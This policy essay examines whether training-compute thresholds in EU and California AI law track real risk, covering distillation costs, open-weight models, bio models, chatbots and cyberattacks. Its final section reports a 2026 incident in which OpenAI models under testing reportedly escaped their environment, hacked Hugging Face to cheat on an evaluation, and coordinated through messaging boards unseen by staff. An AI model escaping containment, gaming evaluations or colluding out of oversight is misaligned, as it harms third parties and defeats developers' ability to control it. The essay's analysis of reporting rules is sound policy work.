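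The researchers tested the model on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The original model solved 8 problems and the fine-tuned one solved 15. The fine-tuned model solved 17 when the researchers also made it reason for longer before answering, so fine-tuning accounts for seven of the nine extra problems. Thirty problems is a small sample, but fine-tuning alone also raised the model's score on graduate-level science questions from 49 to 57 percent.

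The compute added was tiny. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the pre-training data came to 18 trillion tokens. If the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on all of it, the formula 6ND gives:

6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The 1,000 examples contain 4.7 million tokens, and the model went through them five times:

6 × 32 billion × 4.7 million × 5 ≈ 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP

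That is about a millionth of the base model's total. An estimate from chip time, assuming half of peak speed, is nearly three times higher, which makes no practical difference. The European Commission's one-third rule for modifiers would normally apply only above 1.2 × 10^24 operations, which is enough compute for about 250,000 fine-tuning runs like this one.

Counting the compute Gemini used to write the training examples wouldn't change this. The examples were 59,000 reasoning traces, averaging about 3,600 tokens each. Even if Gemini used a trillion parameters for every token, writing them would have taken about 4 × 10^20 operations, less than a two-thousandth of the amount at which someone who modifies a model counts as a provider.

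Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already learned to reason during pre-training and that the fine-tuning only "activates" this ability. If so, the base model's total already included the compute-heavy part of the work, but testing the base model would not have shown how well it could reason after fine-tuning. Careful selection of the training examples also saved a lot of compute. Training on the 1,000 chosen examples gave a score of 15 out of 30, compared with 11 for 1,000 picked at random. Training on all 59,000 gave 16 but took 394 chip-hours instead of 7.

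DeepSeek used the same approach with far more data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning six open-weight models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples prepared with the company's reasoning model R1. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens and totaled 4.3 billion, and the models trained on them two or three times. For the 32-billion-parameter model, also based on Qwen2.5, this works out at about 2 × 10^21 operations, or 0.06 percent of the base model's total.

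That model, trained on R1's answers, scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 AIME, averaged over many attempts. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, it reached only 47.0 percent. The gains from distillation varied by subject. The smallest distilled model beat GPT-4o on the AIME, 28.9 percent to 9.3, but lost to it on graduate-level science, 33.8 percent to 49.9.

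The choice of teacher matters too. A week after releasing s1, its developers replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's for the same 1,000 questions and repeated the training with the same procedure. The new model scored 50.0 percent on the 2025 AIME, compared with 26.7 percent for the first version.

In another form of distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to possible next tokens. These probabilities carry more information than the correct token alone because they also show which other tokens were plausible. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports three small models trained this way on 1.7 trillion tokens each, using an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 15 trillion. Training them took between a half and a tenth of the compute of competing small models. But the students' compute totals exclude the teacher's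 pre-training, which took more than ten times as much compute as training all three students.

### Practising a narrow skill

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher if a program can check the answers. To train R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers to each question and scored them automatically, mainly on whether they were correct. It then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

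advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the correct ones. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time.

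DeepSeek-V3's base model met that condition. During reinforcement learning, its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek reports that this run cost about $202,000 and took 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4 percent of the 2.8 million used to train V3. Epoch AI estimated that the run used a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's figures. Even by that estimate, another company doing the same run would have used less than one third of V3's total compute.

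Weaker base models gained less from reinforcement learning, but size alone doesn't determine whether it works. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement, because the models repeated themselves instead of making use of longer reasoning. But a different 7-billion-parameter model, already specialized in mathematics, scored 22.3 percent on the AIME after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9 percent for its ordinary instruction-tuned version.

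*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. In a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as the compute budget grew. That model is tiny by current standards, so the exact shares may not apply to frontier models. In the larger models tested, reinforcement learning improved the success rate on a single attempt but barely changed the chance of at least one success in 16. It mostly made those models more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally.

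A small model can still outperform the strongest general models at a single skill. *How to Train Your Little Dragon* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to write scripts that speed up programs on graphics chips. Its developers fine-tuned it on examples found by automated search, then used reinforcement learning based on how the code ran. When asked to improve existing code, it succeeded 59 percent of the time in producing a correct version at least twice as fast as the original, compared with 17 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

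Pre-training an 8-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens, more than most developers use, would take about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. The New York Times figure for GPT-6 Astra is nearly 600 times higher. The comparison covers only tasks close to what the small model had practised, and nothing suggests that it would do well at others. But a model doesn't need to be good at everything to be dangerous, so this is little comfort to a legislator worried about one dangerous skill.

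### Tools and the software around a model

A model uses a tool by writing a request in a fixed format. The surrounding software carries out the request, for example by running a calculation or opening a web page, and adds the result to the model's input. This doesn't change the model's parameters or its training compute. Tools help most when a task needs something the model lacks, such as exact arithmetic or recent information. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 scored substantially higher with tools than without. It also gives Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as an example of a product whose abilities depend heavily on the software around the model.

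Tools also let a model act outside the conversation. Davidson and colleagues mention researchers who connected a language model to robotic equipment for making chemicals. The risk then depends on the equipment as well as the model, but a count of training operations doesn't include the equipment or the software that controls it.

Some companies now train a model for the tools it will use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, further trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on code and then used reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its own software. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the resulting model, Composer 2.5, ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. An evaluator who tested the model without Cursor's software could easily underestimate it.

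### When anyone can modify the model

A company that publishes its model's parameters can no longer decide who fine-tunes the model or on what data. Prime Intellect, for example, built a reasoning model from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, another developer's open model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company ran the reinforcement learning on up to 512 chips and that the resulting model outperformed many larger ones.

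Prime Intellect named its base model, but not every developer does. Cursor launched Composer 2, the predecessor of Composer 2.5, in March 2026 without mentioning Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the connection after users spotted references to Kimi. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) adds that Kimi employees had investigated the model, and quotes a Cursor co-founder calling the omission "a miss". Moonshot said the use was part of an "authorized commercial partnership" in a statement quoted in Willison (2026).

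The European one-third rule would also cover Composer 2. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from Kimi K2.5. Cursor's own share was therefore about three times the base model's total, or nine times the amount that normally makes a modifier a provider. If Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10^24 operations, Composer 2 is also over the European threshold of 10^25. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor used its share of the compute, first to continue pre-training on a large data set made up mostly of code and then for reinforcement learning.

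So the rule works for an identifiable company that adds a lot of compute. It doesn't cover people who make changes as small as those in s1, and they may never announce a product that anyone could examine. Erben and colleagues point out that frequent updates already make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one. Another study, which the Commission's science service published alongside their report, proposes deciding this by how much the model's behaviour has changed. That could catch a small modification with large effects, but only if someone tests the modified model.

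Changing a model can also make the original developer's test results inaccurate. An evaluator who tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the AIME would have reported 8 correct answers, but 26 minutes of further training would have made that figure badly out of date. Further training can also weaken a model's safeguards, whether or not anyone intends it to.

Some safeguards don't come with a model's parameters. DeepSeek's own service runs a separate system that checks for risky questions and answers. In the company's tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 8.5 percent of the questions with that system and 25.2 percent without it. People who download R1 don't get the system, so the lower figure doesn't apply to their copies. DeepSeek advises them to add their own checks.

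### How much still depends on large training runs

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that every model discussed here started from somebody's expensive pre-training. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that further advances may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Davidson and colleagues found that many enhancements work only once a model is large enough. After building two models on Kimi K2.5, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger one from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

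This is a good reason to expect the most capable general models to keep coming from large runs, and Epoch AI expects the same. But a run can be large by ordinary standards and still fall below the legal thresholds, as the runs for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B did. If a base model from such a run is strong enough for someone to develop a dangerous skill from it, stronger models elsewhere don't reduce the danger. Caputo also expects more companies to reach the frontier if progress depends less on pre-training, which would leave regulators with more developers to watch.

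Another reply is that a distilled model depends on a stronger teacher, so regulators who have examined the teacher have a rough idea of what the student could do. The distilled models from early 2025 scored below their teachers on the AIME. R1 scored 79.8 percent and its best student 72.6, while s1's Gemini teacher scored 60.0 and s1 scored 56.7.

But R1 was itself below both thresholds, so neither would have led a regulator to examine it. The teacher's ability also isn't a firm limit on what a distilled model can do. DeepSeek left reinforcement learning out of its distilled models and says that adding it could improve them substantially. The small model that beat GPT-6 Astra learned from automated search and from running code, which can produce results better than any existing model's answers.

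The law could also make the original developer responsible for changes it can foresee. Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer", under which protective measures begin below the level of capability currently considered dangerous, to allow for later improvements. Developers could estimate how large the buffer should be by fine-tuning their own models and adding tools before release. This would be affordable, since s1's 7 chip-hours would cost about $14 at $2 an hour.

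However, a developer can only try the methods and teacher models that exist at the time. Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5 appeared in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1. Alibaba couldn't have tested what its model would learn from R1's answers, and it had no way to recall the copies people had already downloaded. The developer of a closed model can test it again when a new method appears and restrict access if necessary.

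The duty to leave a buffer would also have to apply to developers of models like Qwen2.5-32B, whose training compute was too low to trigger the safety duties in either Europe or California. A regulator could instead build the buffer into the threshold. To allow for a fivefold compute-equivalent gain, it would lower the European threshold from 10^25 to 2 × 10^24, which would cover both Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3. The lower threshold would also cover many models that nobody will ever make dangerous, and a fivefold allowance would still be too small for some of the gains researchers had measured by 2023.

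## What separates a capable model from a harmful one

Whether a model causes harm depends on what it can do, what it tends to do, who can reach it, which safeguards surround it, how many people use it and how well its targets defend themselves. Training compute bears directly only on what the model can do, so lowering a compute threshold to allow for later improvements still leaves out the other factors. Two companies could each spend 5 × 10^25 operations training identical models, but the risks would differ if one published the parameters and the other sold monitored access to known customers.

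The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, divides the sources of risk in much the same way. It lists capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and propensities, such as a tendency to deceive or discriminate. It also lists a model's circumstances, including how the developer releases it, how many people use it, how easily someone can remove its safeguards, and the balance between attackers and defenders. A company that signs the code should consider the whole list, but only for models already classed as posing systemic risk, and for most models that classification is based on training compute.

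A simple calculation shows how much the other parts can matter:

expected successful attacks = attempts × share that get past safeguards × success rate

In a hypothetical case, a strong model gives an attacker a 40 percent chance of success, 1,000 people try to misuse it, and its safeguards stop 99 percent of them, so four attacks succeed. A weaker model gives only a 10 percent chance, but anyone can download it and run it without safeguards, and 500 of 5,000 attempts succeed. If the targets fixed their worst weaknesses and cut that success rate to 1 percent, the number would fall to 50. More training compute can raise the success rate, but it doesn't directly affect how many people attempt misuse or what share of them the safeguards stop.

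### Which risks rise with compute

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely scores on safety tests follow training compute. They took compute totals for 21 chat models from published figures or the formula 6ND, ranked the models by compute and by test score, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the gap between a model's two ranks. A result of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 means they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues scored every test so that a higher number was safer. A negative correlation therefore means that risk grows with compute.

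| What a high score means | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|
| Little hazardous knowledge of biology | −0.91 |
| Little hazardous knowledge of hacking | −0.86 |
| Little hazardous knowledge of chemistry | −0.83 |
| Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.32 |
| Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards (three methods) | −0.23 to −0.09 |
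| Shows little social bias (three tests) | −0.18 to 0.34 |
| Recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | 0.83 |

Hazardous knowledge rose steeply with compute, which is good evidence for the link between compute and risk that regulators rely on. The correlation was 0.91 across 21 models, which means that a model's rank by compute and its rank by hazardous knowledge typically differed by about two and a half places. Larger models did better on some measures, repeating fewer misconceptions and recognizing moral norms more reliably. Knowing the norms didn't make them behave better, though. Sycophancy, or flattering agreement with the user, got worse with scale. Resistance to misuse and most kinds of social bias had little to do with compute, so a regulator could learn almost nothing about them from how much compute was used in training.

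The study is less useful for deciding where to set a threshold. Its sample ran from a model with half a billion parameters to models such as Llama-3 70B, and models across so wide a range are fairly easy to rank. The ranking could be much less accurate among models within a factor of ten of one another, where legal disputes arise. Llama-3 70B, one of the strongest in the sample, took about 6 × 10^24 operations to train. That is below the European threshold, so the study can't show whether anything changes at 10^25 or 10^26. The study also predates reasoning models.

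There is also some doubt about what the hazard tests measure. The scores come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions. Ren and colleagues found that WMDP scores had an absolute correlation of 0.81 to 0.88 with general ability, while ordinary ability tests correlated with one another at only 0.675 on average. A model may do well on WMDP largely because it is good at science exams. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing chemical and biological dangers, concludes that general scientific skill makes a model's operational knowledge of hazards look greater than it is unless evaluators separate the questions by how specific they are. Accuracy was up to 16.8 points lower on a narrower subset of its questions than on the full set. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, had the largest drop, but the much newer Kimi K3 still lost 14.8 points.

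The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that success on written or simulated tasks may not predict success in a laboratory. It also describes unlearning, a technique that lowered models' WMDP scores while largely preserving their general abilities. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can therefore differ in how much hazardous knowledge they reveal. But a low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, and someone with access to the model's parameters may be able to restore it.

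Safeguards vary even more than knowledge does. AISI had experts try to find a method that would reliably get past the safeguards on biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. They succeeded against both, but one system took about 40 times as much effort. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute thinks such differences are "usually driven by how much company effort and resource" went into the defences. That fits the weak correlations in Ren and colleagues' data, since a company can buy a great deal of compute and still spend very little on safeguards.

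### Specialized models that need little compute

Evo 2 and ESM3 learn from biological sequences much as a language model learns from text. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, released Evo 2 in February 2025. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, each of which counts as one token:

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

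The start-up EvolutionaryScale reported using 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train the largest version of ESM3, a protein model it announced in June 2024. Training Grok 4 took more than 200 times as much compute as training Evo 2.

Evo 2's training compute is 22 times the threshold of 10^23 operations that President Biden's order set for biological models, and ESM3's is 11 times. But Evo 2 reaches only 22 percent of the European threshold for general models and 2 percent of California's. The order stopped applying about a month before Evo 2 came out.

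The state laws probably exclude specialized models like these no matter how much compute they use, and so does the AI Act. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which Cohere quotes, requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks.

The 10^23 threshold would have brought both models to a regulator's attention, but it was a poor guide to how dangerous they were. Arc trained Evo 2 without data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Another developer could train a smaller model on those viruses, stay below 10^23 and produce something more hazardous. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective and selective safeguard but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. So a regulator would need to know what data the developer used and whether outsiders can retrain the model.

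*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends testing biological models before release for skills such as generating hazardous sequences, predicting how virulent a pathogen would be and evading screening. It also recommends repeating the tests after someone has deliberately fine-tuned the model to cause harm. This is expensive for large models, and passing wouldn't prove that a model is harmless. However, a user of Evo 2 still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill to do anything with a sequence it proposes, so it is uncertain how much these models add to the danger.

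Weapons provide clearer examples of harm from small systems. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes Ukrainian forces using models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. It also describes a Chinese data set for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. The paper argues against the belief that danger depends mainly on how much compute went into a system, a belief it finds in both US export controls and Biden's order.

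The examples refute that belief, but careful defenders of thresholds, such as Heim and Koessler, don't hold it. A state law on AI companies also wouldn't govern what an army puts on its drones. Gupta and Reddie are more persuasive when they point out that the order cited biological, chemical and cyber dangers as its reason for acting, but used training compute to decide which models to examine.

### Companion chatbots

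Character.AI runs a service on which people talk with chatbots that play invented or imitated characters. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the company over her 14-year-old son's suicide. Her complaint, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, alleged that he had become dependent on one of the chatbots and that the company had failed to protect young users. Other families brought similar suits. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the Florida claims to proceed. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle that case and several others. No trial has established how far the chatbots contributed to the deaths.

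Character.AI didn't publish a training total for the model involved. But five months after the boy died in February 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations, so the model was almost certainly below California's threshold. It needed only the ability to hold a convincing and affectionate conversation, which isn't a rare skill.

The families blame the way the company offered that ability to users. They say that children could use the service, that its characters encouraged attachment, and that the company did too little when a user talked about suicide. Compute may be connected to a chatbot's tendencies, since sycophancy increased with scale in Ren and colleagues' data. But their test measured whether a model repeats the user's preferred answer to a question, which is very different from emotional dependence.

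Even a model above the threshold could cause this kind of harm without meeting the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, which counts only the harm from a single incident. Deaths in separate households are not counted together, however many there are. The European code is broader and lists public mental health among the matters providers should consider. It also treats large-scale manipulation as a systemic risk, but a provider whose model is outside the systemic-risk class has no duty to examine either.

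### Cheap models and automated attacks

In November 2026, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* of "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers were using software built for security testing, in which an AI agent searches a network for weaknesses and exploits them. The NCSC named six of these programs, including Artex, which was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

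The agency attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to the wide availability of this software, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell illicit access to closed models, so some of the attackers may have been using models above a compute threshold. The NCSC named no models in Martin's account, so nobody can tell how many of the attacks used models from large training runs. Whether they used open models or resellers, the attackers avoided the developer's control over who uses the model.

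None of the weaknesses the agents exploited was new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the NCSC had seen. The agents' advantages were speed, exhaustive searching and low running costs. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long. Defenders use AI as well. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, though these fixes protect only the organisations that install them.

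AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models with earlier closed models on 70 hacking tasks and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier on the tasks and about seven months earlier on the networks. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. On tasks that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. An attacker with $1,000 could therefore complete 80 such tasks using Opus or about 3,600 using DeepSeek.

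DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but its safeguards barely hindered the testers, who just asked again. The simulated networks had no active defenders, though, so the results are better evidence about poorly protected organisations than about well-protected ones. On the main simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro also did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier, which wasn't among the leaders even then.

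Capability still matters. On 1 December the NCSC followed its warning with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built, in which the designers had planted no flaw. The autumn attacks relied on old weaknesses and cheap tools. Good routine security gives less protection against a model that can find new weaknesses.

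### Whether other laws cover these cases

Defenders of compute thresholds reply to all three cases that the thresholds are for rare, very large harms from general models, and that legislators should deal with chatbots, biology tools and ordinary cybercrime in other laws. The experts who led the drafting of the European code take a similar view. They wrote it assuming that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, because the AI Act is concerned with risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They worry that the 10^25 threshold will soon cover hundreds of models. The code states that other EU laws complement it.

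This is a fair account of what the thresholds are for, and a law covering every harm from AI would be hard to enforce. But the reply works only if the other laws exist. Bommasani and colleagues advised California to review its existing powers, partly to find out where it needed new ones.

The reply works well for companion chatbots. The families could sue under ordinary liability law without showing how much compute the model had used. California also passed SB 243, which has applied since January 2026 and requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also regularly remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. These duties depend on what the product does and who uses it, which are much more closely tied to the harm than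 training compute is. But the law came too late to protect the boy in Florida, and people can sue only after they have been harmed.

The reply is weakest for biological models. A biological weapon is the kind of rare, very large harm that the thresholds are supposed to address, so it makes little sense to leave these models to other rules. US law makes it a crime to develop such a weapon, and laboratories must register before they work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Those rules govern people and materials, and don't require the developer of a biological model to test it before publishing it. The one federal rule that came close, the 10^23 reporting threshold, is no longer in force, and none of the three states has replaced it.

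Cyberattacks fall in between. Hacking is already a crime, for example under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, and the EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations in important sectors to manage security risks and report serious incidents. Since most of the autumn attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, enforcing these security duties would probably do more good than moving a compute threshold. Criminal law helps less, because attackers are often abroad and hard to identify.

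Neither kind of law deals with the release of the models that attackers use. A compute threshold may cover the first model with a new hacking skill but miss the open-weight models that gain the same skill four to seven months later, according to AISI's figures. Any duty to test those models would have to apply before their developers published them.

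## How California's compute line met the incidents of 2026

SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when, in July 2026, two OpenAI models under internal testing escaped an isolated environment and gained access to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, according to Constantin. OpenAI announced the hack itself, but the law didn't require it to tell the state. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports the state's position that the incident fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold.

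The word "threshold" could refer here to training compute or to the amount of harm. If the models had used too little training compute to be covered, the legislature may need a lower compute threshold or a different measure. Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't have helped if the hack did too little harm to count. The law may also have left out models still under internal testing.

The legislature passed SB 53 largely to gather evidence. In its findings, *California SB 53* (2025) calls timely incident reports "essential" for informing the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a way to produce evidence for later policies, and write that California still has to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. By that standard, missing the Hugging Face hack was a failure.

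A report would have come only after the hack, and it would have been confidential because the California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's Public Records Act. State officials could have passed it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the public would still have depended on OpenAI's own announcement.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of "critical safety incident." A frontier developer must report any such incident involving one of its frontier models within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

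| Kind of incident | What else the definition requires | The Hugging Face hack |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's parameters, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | Poor fit, since the models got into another company's servers |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | On the natural reading, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | No sign of harm on that scale |
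| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no reported injuries |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | Arguable |

Only the last kind can apply before anyone is hurt, so it offers the best argument that OpenAI should have reported the hack. The models got around OpenAI's controls, and their break-in at a real company is some evidence that they could carry out a more damaging attack. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the models were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. This suggests that OpenAI hadn't designed the test to provoke a breakout, so the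 exception for such tests probably wouldn't apply.

The deception requirement is harder to meet. A model that exploits a weakness to leave a test environment doesn't necessarily deceive anyone. OpenAI staff later said that the models had worked together through messaging boards without human involvement. Hidden cooperation might be closer to what the legislature meant, but activity that nobody noticed isn't automatically deceptive. The state evidently didn't think the incident qualified.

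### Harm, compute or testing

The best evidence that the harm requirement excluded the hack is the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September. He told the Government Operations Agency to consider updating the definition of critical safety incidents to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large frontier developers had recently reported. He would have had little reason to ask for this if the existing definition already covered those incidents. The order doesn't mention training compute.

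European law has a similar gap, even though its compute threshold is ten times lower than California's. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote the Act's definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added rules for models. The definition covers only incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI thinks only harm to property or the environment could plausibly describe the Hugging Face hack. The EU's voluntary code of practice does better by setting a reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

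In a December post, McCandlish revealed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations. According to IT之家, McCandlish also wrote that relying on the compute threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In November, the Government Operations Agency produced *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the report Newsom had ordered. None of the three recommendations in the governor's summary mentions training compute. One calls for wider incident reporting, which fits the harm explanation better than McCandlish's.

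McCandlish could still be right that the compute threshold was enough to exclude the hack. SB 53 applies the threshold to both the company and the model. OpenAI almost certainly qualifies as a frontier developer, since Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 above 10^26 operations. But the duty to report covers only incidents involving a frontier model, so a developer that has trained one very large model doesn't have to report incidents that involve only its smaller models.

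Outsiders can't easily tell whether the two models in the July test were above the threshold, because the leading developers keep their training totals secret. The New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 operations for GPT-6 Astra would help only if Astra was one of the two. Compute is a more plausible explanation for Anthropic's breakouts, since most of its models this year were below the threshold, but that still depends on which models escaped.

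The legislature added part of this restriction late. According to the California Assembly, legislators narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, partly by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and instead required the Department of Technology to make annual recommendations. Under the earlier wording, the state might have been able to cover more developers without a new bill, but that power would not have changed the definition of a critical safety incident.

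Internal testing is the weakest of the three explanations, because SB 53 also covers models that a company hasn't released. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a model's development and use as well as its release. The law requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The form for reporting an incident must also include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use.

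SB 53 may have a smaller gap for models still in training. If a developer plans to use 2 × 10^26 operations and loses control of the model after 6 × 10^25, the law already covers the developer, because it counts the compute a developer intends to use. But it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The developer could argue that its partly trained model wasn't yet a frontier model, so it had no incident to report.

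### What the proposed changes would fix

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It would define such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

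The word "could" would fix the main problem with the current definition, because a developer wouldn't have to wait for someone to be hurt. The proposal is still narrow. A model that escaped its test environment and moved through OpenAI's own network might not count, because no third party's information would be at risk. The proposal also refers to frontier models, so unless the legislature changed that term too, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could hack another company without creating a duty to report.

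One of Quiroz-Gutierrez's sources, the chief executive Darren Kimura, worries that OpenAI can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than its competitors. That cost could be substantial, since OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and use a meaningful amount of compute. But few small companies would have to pay it as long as the rules cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kimura's objection would be stronger if California lowered that threshold.

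Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold. McCandlish says the company called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June, so the proposal came before the Hugging Face hack. A lower threshold would bring many more models under the law, but it wouldn't change what counts as a critical safety incident.

In his September order, Newsom also asked whether California should place independent verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories, have outsiders check safety documents, and require a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the kill switch came from SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. Most of these measures would increase scrutiny of covered companies, but the same compute threshold would still determine which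 companies are covered.

The November recommendations went further. The governor's summary calls for wider incident reporting, verified procedures for shutting models down, and state standards that all AI companies would have to follow. If "all AI companies" is meant literally, as it seems to be, compute would no longer determine whether a company has any duties. The standards would then cover dangerous models below the threshold, but also small companies that SB 53 deliberately spared. The effect on both would depend on how demanding the standards were.

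These are still recommendations. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. The Department of Technology must separately make its first recommendations about SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027. The statute lists frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer for review, but not critical safety incident. The department could therefore meet SB 53's requirements and recommend a better compute threshold without addressing the clearest cause of the July failure.

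### How much the compute threshold contributed

Applying SB 1047 to the hack helps separate the effect of the compute threshold from the effect of the incident definition, because the bill used the same 10^26 threshold, along with a cost test. It would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a covered model acting on its own without a user's request. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom was wrong to prefer the narrower law.

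| Rule | Compute threshold | Would OpenAI have had to report the hack? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 10^26 | No, according to the state |
| SB 53 with Anthropic's threshold | 10^25 | Probably not, because the harm requirement would be the same |
| SB 53 with OpenAI's incident definition | 10^26 | Yes, if the models were above the threshold |
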